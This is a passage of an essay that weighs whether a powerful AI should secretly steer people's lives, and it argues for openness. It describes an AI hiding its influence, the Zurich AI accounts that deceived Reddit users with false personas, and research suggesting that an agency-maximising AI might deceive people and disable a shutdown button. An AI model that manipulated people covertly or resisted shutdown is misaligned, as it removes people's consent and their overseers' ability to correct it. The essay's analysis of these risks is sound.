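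In his reply, *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, Crutchfield says these conditions would also rule out tobacco taxes, fluoridated water, and quarantine for a new disease nobody understands yet. He is probably right that the conditions are too strict. But the people affected by these policies know about them and can vote against them, so his examples don't show that public health ethics allows a government to hide what it is doing.

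Zambrano's other objection is that secrecy reduces autonomy, because people who know that a drug has changed their desires can examine the new ones and accept or reject them. Crutchfield answers that if people could do this, the drug wouldn't work. He adds that people usually can't escape an influence just by knowing about it. For example, two squares of the same grey look different against light and dark backgrounds, even to someone who knows that they match.

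These two answers are in tension. If people who know about the drug can defeat it, secrecy is necessary but takes away a real power to resist. If knowing makes no difference, as with the grey squares, secrecy takes away no such power, but the drug would work just as well without it. Crutchfield partly accepts this, concluding that openness may be preferable if people can't resist the drug anyway, unless the knowledge would be too great a burden, and that this is partly a question for experiments.

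Zambrano also imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people's desires worse. They accept the new desires as their own, so the desires are authentic by Crutchfield's standard. Crutchfield agrees, and says that every desire has some outside cause, as when a display at the front of a shop makes someone want watermelon. But a shopper can see the display and walk past it. And if the evil genius preserves authenticity equally well, authenticity can't be a reason to trust a hidden AI, because people would feel just as much themselves under a malevolent AI.

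### How much risk openness adds

Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, takes no side on whether a secret or an open programme is better, but thinks Crutchfield hasn't made his case for secrecy. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), Crutchfield argued that an intrusion on someone's liberty is smaller if she doesn't know about it. Austin-Eames replies that ignorance only makes people think they have more liberty, without removing any obstacles or giving them more control. People also can't dissent from a programme they have never heard of, or decide for themselves, as they could under an open one, whether avoiding the drug is worth a fine.

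Crutchfield also cites evidence that people are happy for policies to be made out of their sight, as long as they can look into them if they want to. As Austin-Eames says, a secret programme does not meet that condition.

Austin-Eames's most useful point is that Crutchfield should weigh the loss of trust against how much more likely openness makes the catastrophe. Crutchfield instead weighs it against the catastrophe itself, which would obviously be worse. Austin-Eames gives the example of Covid-19 vaccination. In the summer of 2021, only 3% of people in the UK refused the vaccine. If the government had disguised it as a flu jab, it might have reached everyone, but he doubts that the last 3% would have been worth the deception and the risk of being found out.

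The vaccine example probably makes openness about the drug look safer than it would be. A vaccination campaign can work very well if it reaches 97% of the population, but Persson and Savulescu fear that a single person could cause ultimate harm, and the remaining 3% of the UK is about two million people. Crutchfield also points out that the most worrying people are those with no interest in becoming better, and they seem likely to refuse the drug. Still, Austin-Eames is right that Crutchfield needs a number here and doesn't have one.

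He adds that many people might be pleased to hear about the drug, because they would learn that their neighbours were about to become less violent and less racist, and that they themselves might be better parents. Crutchfield counts the misery that knowing would cause some people but leaves out the pleasure it would give others. The same is true of a hidden AI. Some people would find life less meaningful if they learned about the protector god, but others would be reassured to know that something was preventing nuclear war.

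### Whether help has to be hidden to work

Experiments on nudges, such as putting certain foods at eye level in a cafeteria, test a mild version of Crutchfield's claim that people who know about an influence will resist it. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark".

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in total, that compared a nudge with the same nudge plus a message disclosing it. People were slightly more likely to do what the nudge encouraged when they were told about it (effect size 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). By the usual convention even an effect of 0.2 is small, though Bruns and colleagues call this one medium-sized.

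The advantage for openness may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish striking results) put it at about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also included people who got no nudge, disclosed and covert nudges did about equally well. Some disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, giving them a reason to comply unrelated to openness. But even the pessimistic estimates give little support to Bovens's idea that disclosure ruins a nudge.

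Disclosure also had no clear effect on negative reactions, such as feeling that the nudge threatened one's freedom (0.05, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.10). These reactions are closer to Tegmark's concern, though learning that a website ticked a box for you is very different from learning that a superintelligence has been running your life.

About 88% of the effects came from defaults, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory, with little at stake. Defaults may still work when disclosed because they save people effort, whether or not people know who chose them. Some of a hidden AI's methods would also still work. If a drunk man learns that an AI drained his car battery, he still can't drive home that night, though he might buy a spare battery the next morning.

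Disclosure might weaken persuasion more easily, because people can discount an argument if they distrust its source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

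The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). They moved only 0.11 points more than people who saw no label. The confidence interval for that second comparison includes a loss of up to about 1.7 points, so a small penalty is possible, but the label clearly didn't eliminate the effect. Older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

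Other researchers have found a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written. These results are mostly ratings, though, and people can rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it.

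The labels in Gallegos's experiment told people who wrote a message, but not its purpose. When Smith and colleagues exposed a chatbot's harmful aim, the chatbot lost most of its influence. Disclosing nudges, many of which encouraged things like healthy choices or donations, made little difference. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that people resist an influence much more when they learn it is bad for them than when they learn only that it exists. If that is right, a benevolent AI has less reason to hide than a malevolent one.

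### Policies nobody could announce

Even if hidden help worked better, some philosophers would still rule it out. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. One of his examples is rebellion, which plotters have to keep secret to succeed.

Kant reasoned that if everybody would resist a plan once they heard about it, the plan must threaten them with some injustice. His test forbids the secrecy of both Asimov's Machines and Tegmark's protector god AI, but his reasoning is stronger against the Machines, because Calvin thinks they may be hiding a future that people would resist. The protector god hides mainly because knowing about it would spoil people's feeling of control, much as telling a patient that her pill is a placebo might spoil the effect.

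Kant also warned that passing the publicity test doesn't make an action just, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide his plans. Tegmark's benevolent dictator, for example, announces its rules to everybody and executes people who break them.

John Rawls used a similar condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose to govern their society if they assumed that everyone would know the principles. This rules out any principle that works only while people are ignorant of it. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein apply a version of this condition to nudges, arguing that a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend to its own citizens.

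This publicity condition allows some secrets. Police forces can say openly that they use unmarked cars, because drivers can know such cars exist without knowing which ones they are. A government could defend the God Machine in the same way, since people know it exists and only its interventions are secret. It couldn't openly defend an AI whose existence is secret. The AI's makers might be willing to defend it if people found out, but until then the people living under it would have no chance to disagree.

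In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it can be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Suppose breaking a promise would do some good, but would do more harm if other people heard about it and started breaking theirs. If nobody ever hears about it, that harm doesn't occur. Sidgwick saw that this doctrine could itself do harm if it became popular, and concluded that utilitarians should keep it fairly quiet.

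Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides society into an elite who know the real reasons for the rules and a population who follow the rules without knowing why. If an AI's influence were fully hidden, the elite might include no humans.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that doing something and publicly recommending it are separate acts with separate consequences, so one can be right and the other wrong. They also think a utilitarian can explain why secret morality seems so objectionable. It is useful for people to disapprove of secret acts of this kind, so a utilitarian can be glad that they do and still think a particular one was right.

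This is a good defence of an occasional secret act, such as a doctor quietly breaking a rule to save a patient, but a weaker defence of an AI that stays hidden for generations. Disapproval of secrecy is useful partly because people who act in secret often misjudge what is good for others, and nobody can tell them so. An AI deciding whether to hide should count this risk against its plan. A utilitarian also has to consider what happens if people find out.

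### An experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich experiment is a small example of what happens when people find out. Researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) dates the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025. According to The Decoder, the researchers posted 1,783 comments and users didn't notice. Comments tailored to the person the AI was answering did best, with a success rate of 18%. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports the claim that the AI's posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans' posts.

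Besides posing as humans, the accounts claimed false identities and experiences. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas that included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers also falsely told the model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent.

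The project's supporters claimed a public benefit. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the project was about AI's potential to reduce polarisation in political debate. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), puts more emphasis on the danger that malicious people could use AI to manipulate public opinion. Both are good reasons to do research, but the people the accounts were meant to persuade would have benefited little from either.

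The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025, and about 1,500 comments followed. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", but the researchers weren't legally bound to take its advice. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It argued at first that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings, but the researchers then decided not to publish, so the public lost much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception.

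The university called the risks minimal and gave trauma as its example, which suggests it was thinking about how the comments might affect readers. The critics were more worried about the effect of the discovery. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Some of this harm falls on honest people. If a real rape survivor tells her story on the forum, people may now ask her to prove she is human.

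The case is little help in estimating how likely people are to discover a hidden AI, since users didn't notice this one. It is also only rough evidence of how much damage discovery does, because the angry comments show that people felt wronged, but not how many left the forum or how long the distrust lasted. People might also be more forgiving of an AI that had been trying to help them, as Martin's assistant was with his mole.

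But the researchers could have learned a good deal openly. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum. Gallegos's results suggest that an AI can also argue persuasively when it is identified as an AI, although it can't then claim to have been raped.

One reader of Retraction Watch proposed a compromise borrowed from the ethicist Sissela Bok. If you can't ask people to approve a particular secret, such as a war plan, you can still ask them to approve secrets of that type. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The reader suspected that most members would have said no, which seems to make it more important to ask them.

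### What secrecy would have to gain

In a simple model, the benefits of secrecy depend on the risk of discovery. Suppose that hiding the AI makes people better off by *b* units a year, compared with the same AI helping openly. Each year they have a chance *h* of discovering the secret. Discovery ends the yearly gain and causes *L* units of harm, in grief and lost trust. The secret lasts 1/*h* years on average, so the expected gain is *b*/*h*, and secrecy does more good than harm only if *b*/*h* is greater than *L*.

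Suppose, purely for illustration, that secrecy gains *b* = 1 unit a year and the chance of discovery is *h* = 1% a year. The secret then lasts 100 years on average and gains 100 units, so on average secrecy does more good than harm if discovery does less than 100 units of harm. But if discovery does 50 units of harm, there is still about a 40% chance that people find out within the first 50 years, before the gains have made up for that harm.

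The model so far holds only if the AI is right about what is good for people. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, and that its mistake does 10 units of harm a year. People who know about the AI notice and correct the mistake after 5 years, but if the AI is secret, the mistake continues until people discover the AI, which takes 100 years on average. Secrecy therefore adds 95 years of harm, or 950 units, and a 5% chance of that is an expected harm of 47.5 units. Secrecy now does more good than harm only if *L* is below 52.5.

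This calculation favors secrecy by assuming that people correct the mistake as soon as they discover the AI, and that they get the benefit of secrecy even while the AI is harming them. If they get that benefit only when the AI is right, the expected gain falls from 100 to 95, and the limit on *L* falls to 47.5.

The table shows the largest loss from discovery at which secrecy would still do as much good as harm, with the other figures unchanged. A negative number means that secrecy does more harm than good even if discovery causes no loss.

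| Yearly chance of discovery | AI certainly right | 5% chance it is wrong | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 52.5 | 5 | −90 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 502.5 | 5 | −990 |

When the AI's chance of error is below 10%, hiding it better makes secrecy more worthwhile. At 10%, better hiding makes no difference, because each extra year of secrecy is expected to do as much harm as good. Above 10%, better hiding leaves people worse off.

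The model also treats the loss *L* as fixed, but it would probably grow the longer the secrecy lasts, because someone who learns that an AI has been arranging her life would have more years to rethink. If *L* grows by half a unit for every year of secrecy, it will have grown by 50 on average when people find out. With a 5% chance of error, the part of *L* that doesn't depend on time would then have to be below 2.5 for secrecy to do more good than harm.

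A defender of the hidden AI could choose numbers more favorable to secrecy. The chance of error might be one in a thousand, or people might trust an open AI so much that its mistakes would be just as hard to correct as a hidden AI's. If openness wouldn't lead to any correction, the error term disappears and only *b*, *h* and *L* matter.

But *b* counts only what secrecy adds. If an AI secretly saves a million lives that it could have saved openly, those lives add nothing to *b*. The deaths it allows so that the accident figures look normal reduce *b*. The extra good that people get from not knowing about the AI's influence increases *b*, but nobody has measured it. If the deaths outweigh that good, *b* is negative, and secrecy does harm even if people never find out.

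The chance of error is just as hard to estimate, and under full secrecy the AI would have to estimate it alone. An AI that is wrong about what is good for people may also underestimate its chance of being wrong. If it used that low estimate in the model, it would conclude that it should hide its influence, and it would lose the chance to be corrected by people.

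## Ways to protect people's control without hiding the AI

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they know about the AI. The "protector god" AI that Tegmark describes hides so that people's lives keep feeling meaningful, but an AI could also try to do this openly, by leaving people real decisions to make.

### Better rules

In *Free to Optimize*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares good help to good law. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict rulings and plan around them. He suggests that a superintelligence could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and otherwise not meddle. Because people know gravity doesn't adjust to anyone's needs, they learn how it works and build aeroplanes instead of praying to it.

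For the drunk man outside the bar, a better rule might be that no car starts for a driver over the alcohol limit. Like secretly draining his battery, this would stop him from driving drunk, but he would know about it before his first drink. He could then arrange a lift, and if he thought the limit was too low, he could campaign to raise it.

Yudkowsky uses an example about money to show how tailored help can reduce someone's control. An AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have made nearly all the money yourself, but if you had earned nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. Whatever you earn up to $1,000,000, you end up with the same amount. If the AI instead gave everyone a flat $1,000,000, you would have $1,999,750. It would have helped you far more, but your work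 would also have made more difference, because every dollar you earned would have added to your total.

You couldn't tell from the payment alone how much control you had. If the AI gave you the flat million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, your work would again make no difference. With a published rule, you would know what the AI would have done if you had earned less, as long as someone could check that the AI followed the rule.

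Rules can fail by becoming too complicated. Yudkowsky admits that modern legal systems already have this problem, since nobody can know all the regulations. Simple rules can fail too, because they miss unusual cases. A car that won't start for a drunk driver also won't start for a drunk father whose daughter is bleeding an hour from the nearest ambulance. If the AI makes an exception for him, other people will ask for exceptions too, and the AI will be back to meddling.

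In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. But he says he is "barred" from programming this in directly, because he thinks programmers shouldn't impose their personal philosophies on everyone else, and his preference for being left alone is one of those philosophies. He wants the AI to work out which values people would hold after reflection and adopt those with the most coherent support.

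This procedure wouldn't necessarily produce an AI that acts openly. If the AI concluded that people would, on reflection, prefer a protector god, it could become one. It would then have something like their hypothetical consent, which Enoch thinks can't replace their right to decide. A commenter Yudkowsky addresses as Robin objected that even an AI built this way would act on its makers' idea of what is good, and that many people would see building it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy. He is right that declining to control people isn't another way of controlling them, but his procedure doesn't guarantee that the AI will decline.

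### A public policy with unseen acts

General rules can't deal with every danger. To stop an accidental nuclear launch or a planned murder, an AI might have to act on particular people without warning them. It could still follow a policy that people knew about and had approved, much as drivers know that the police use unmarked cars. People could later debate and reverse this policy, unlike the voters who agree to forget their referendum.

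People might also wonder whether the AI was behind every odd event in their lives. Publishing the number of people whose decisions it changes each year could help. Suppose the AI changes 500 people's decisions a year in a country of 50 million, and everyone is equally likely to be affected. The chance that it changes a given person's decision is then 1 in 100,000 each year, or about 1 in 1,700 over sixty years. Most people could probably accept that and go on treating their decisions as their own. Someone other than the AI would have to check the published numbers, though, because people would otherwise have little reason to trust them.

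A more serious worry is that people who know about a safety net will stop trying. Yudkowsky thinks help can be so reliable that it removes the pressure to use your own strength, and gives the example of children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. He offers no data and admits that not every child who gets too much help turns out badly. He also considers having the AI lie about how reliable its help is. A superintelligence might get away with this, but he objects that people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

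How much less effort people make probably depends on what the safety net covers. Knowing that an AI would prevent an accidental nuclear war wouldn't make Ruth write a worse novel, but knowing that it would find a publisher for anything she wrote might. Drivers are a harder case, because they could get careless if they knew the AI prevented fatal crashes.

Knowing about a safeguard can also make people feel more in control. The off switch in Glass and Singer's noise experiments may have worked this way. But the students could press that switch themselves, whereas people under this AI would depend on someone else to act.

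### Help on request

The AI could instead wait for people to ask. Ruth could tell it to point out weak chapters but never to rewrite a sentence. Martin could ask it to warn him about his health and leave the rest of his life alone. Both would know what they had agreed to and could change their minds the next day. Ruth could probably still feel the book was hers, judging by the studies of writing with AI.

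But people don't always know what to ask for. Martin, who avoids doctors, may never think to request health warnings. The assistant could ask whether he wants to hear about something in his holiday photos, which would worry him a little but leave the choice to him. If he says no, he may die of a cancer that would have been caught if he had seen the Sunday night story.

Being able to refuse also means less if people lose a lot by refusing. If every other accountant in town uses the AI, an accountant who refuses may lose her clients. Help on request can't replace rules that protect other people, because the drunk man would turn it down.

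### An AI that holds back

An AI could have the power to run people's lives and choose not to use it. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) says designers could probably make a superintelligence humble, cautious and "multilateral". It would take seriously that people who disagreed with it might be right, just as a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students can admit that one of them may have interpreted him better. Before doing anything disruptive, it would seek others' approval, try a small step and wait for the results. It could argue for its view, but it wouldn't manipulate anyone.

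Schwitzgebel objects to agents that do whatever they calculate is best, because each becomes "a decider for the world". An action that needs only one agent can happen even if 99% of agents oppose it. Suppose a hundred AIs independently consider a drastic intervention, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly favouring it. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If they need a majority, the chance that they intervene is close to zero. Requiring a majority would protect people much less if the AIs had similar training and tended to make the same mistakes.

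Restraint can fail by letting people suffer. Schwitzgebel imagines a superintelligence inspired by Daoism that values human life much as a nature lover values wild animals, and lets nature take its "sometimes painful course". In a comment on the post, Jared Harris warned that this attitude could slide into invisible manipulation. He quoted a saying that when the best leader's work is done, the people say "We did it ourselves!", which is almost exactly what the protector god wants people to think. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree with the warning. Harris later added that such an AI might feel free to manage people or experiment on them. As a safeguard, he preferred the give and take between the professor and her students, which requires the AI to talk to people.

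It is also hard to check whether an AI is really humble. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, looks for limits outside the AI. It argues that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good personality is no substitute for democracy. The author, who works on AI safety, writes that an AI that looks after people like a parent seems "rather close to a benevolent dictator", and points to the American system of checks and balances, which didn't depend on every president being a saint.

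The essay acknowledges that the trend is away from distributed power, because more capable AI has required bigger and more expensive data centres. It says that people can still choose to distribute power, but gives few details about how. Spreading powerful AI widely also increases the number of people who could misuse it, which would alarm Persson and Savulescu. The essay responds that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away too much freedom. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, for instance, but the author thinks the tradeoff wasn't worth it. That lesson may not apply to AI if one person using it could do far more damage than a spy.

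### Making agency the AI's goal

An AI that aimed to make people *feel* in control would have a reason to deceive them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems should protect people's actual control instead. According to one theory they discuss, the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels she caused the result. She is aware of the feeling but not of the comparison, so an AI could produce the feeling just by making sure she got the result she expected.

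They also think it isn't enough for an AI to do what people intend, because the AI may change those intentions. In one of their simulations, a person makes 10,000 choices among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. Random influences change how much she values each action, but she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the action it estimates she values most, which slightly raises how much she values it. The AI's nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing one action almost every time.

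This happens because random pushes mostly cancel out, while pushes in the same direction add up. After 10,000 steps, the random pushes typically come to about 100 times the size of a single push (the square root of 10,000). If the AI always nudges the same way, its nudges come to 50 times that size. The nudges also make the AI more likely to recommend the same action again. The simulation shows how a small, persistent influence could narrow people's choices, but not that real AI systems have this effect.

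Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should calculate the effect of its actions on people's agency, roughly as follows:

1. List the goals open to a person, counting only those that promote well-being.
2. Score each goal, *f*(*g*), for how much it would add to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it.
3. Add up the scores to measure her freedom, *F* = Σ*f*(*g*).
4. Predict the scores after a possible action. If a goal's score would fall, multiply the new score by a penalty weight, ζ, so that gains elsewhere don't easily excuse the loss.
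5. Do this for everyone the action affects, and add the results together to get *K*.
6. Choose the action with the highest total of *K* and the approval the AI expects from the person it is helping.

The penalty in step 4 doesn't work when someone loses a goal completely. Suppose Ruth has three possible careers at fifteen, each with a score of 5. If the AI steered her towards novels, her score for writing would rise to 12 and her score for becoming a vet would fall to 0, so her total would rise from 15 to 17. The penalty changes nothing, because any weight times a score of zero is zero, so *K* favours steering her. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of the loss would work better. If the penalty equalled the loss, her total would be 17 − 5 = 12, and *K* would favour leaving her alone.

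A bigger problem is that someone has to decide which goals promote well-being. Mitelut and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical starting point, but they also think AI systems will increasingly have to decide this. An AI that thought writing novels was bad for Ruth could then leave it off her list.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure a person's power by counting anything she might want, without guessing what she does want. For each possible goal, the AI estimates her chance of reaching it, discounted for delay. In their preferred version, it squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, where each of the four possible outcomes has a 50% chance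 if she picks that toss, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The AI therefore favours giving people options they can rely on. It also gives extra weight to people with little power.

Such an AI would have a reason to be open about its plans. Heitzig and Potham show that, under certain assumptions, it would make binding commitments about how it will behave, because people can achieve more when they know what to expect. It would also check orders that might be mistakes. By their formula, the AI should ask for confirmation once if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from about 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again would lower it slightly.

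Other results suggest that even an AI that cares about people's actual control may deceive them and resist being permanently shut down. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because using the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would make cooperation harder. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising it for differences between what people believe about each other and what it believes about them.

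These are mostly mathematical predictions. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also describes an experiment with a simulated robot in a small grid, where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The goal can therefore produce useful help in a very simple world, but helping a fifteen-year-old choose a career is much harder than helping someone through a locked door.

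Counting every goal doesn't remove value judgments either. If the AI treats every colour of car as a separate goal, a new range of paints could make up for the loss of a career. If it groups colours together, it has decided that the choice of colour matters less. Heitzig and Potham call several settings in their formula "normative", including how strongly it protects the least powerful.

Anyone designing a measure also has to decide what makes an option free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who seems completely free because nothing stops him from turning either way at a junction. Counting the open roads would give the same result even if an AI had spent months making him want to turn left. The thesis *Measuring freedom, and its value* proposes a measure that depends on how robustly people's options are available. That measure might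 give less weight to an option that people have only while a hidden AI allows it, which Sparrow would welcome.

The objection is therefore right that every measure contains values, but that isn't a reason to prefer a hidden AI, which also has to decide what is good for people. If an AI uses a published measure, people can at least object that the measure gives too much weight to paint.

### Comparing the options

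In the table, E marks an entry with some support from experiments or simulations, and A marks one that rests on argument.

| Option | Actual control | Sense of control | Consent | Chance to correct errors | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI | Depends on what it does (A) | Probably high until discovery (E) | None (A) | Very low (A) | Limited by the need to hide (A) |
| Better rules | High if people can understand them (A) | Probably high (A) | Possible by vote (A) | Good if people can change the rules (A) | Moderate, as rules miss unusual cases (A) |
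| Public policy, unseen acts | High outside the areas it covers (A) | Uncertain (A) | To the policy, not to each act (A) | Moderate, with outside checks (A) | High for rare disasters (A) |
| Help on request | High if refusing is affordable (A) | High if people direct the help (E) | Yes (A) | Good if people know its aims (E) | High, but only for those who ask (A) |
| Restraint | High (A) | Probably high (A) | Sought before major acts (A) | Good while the restraint lasts (A) | Low to moderate (A) |
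| Agency as the goal | High if the measure is right (E) | Uncertain (A) | Not guaranteed (A) | Uncertain, as it may resist removal (A) | Potentially high (A) |

The evidence is limited even where the table has an E. The evidence on the hidden AI comes mainly from Geer, Davison and Gatchel's experiment with electric shocks. The evidence on correcting errors comes from Smith and colleagues' test of labels on a manipulative chatbot, and the evidence on agency as a goal comes only from simulations.

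A country could combine several of these options, such as a public rule for drunk drivers, a policy of acting unseen to prevent accidental nuclear launches, and help for novelists who ask for it. None of them would preserve the sense of purpose of a doctor who spends thirty years looking for a cure that the AI already has. But an open AI could give her the cure in the first year, and she could decide how to spend the remaining years.
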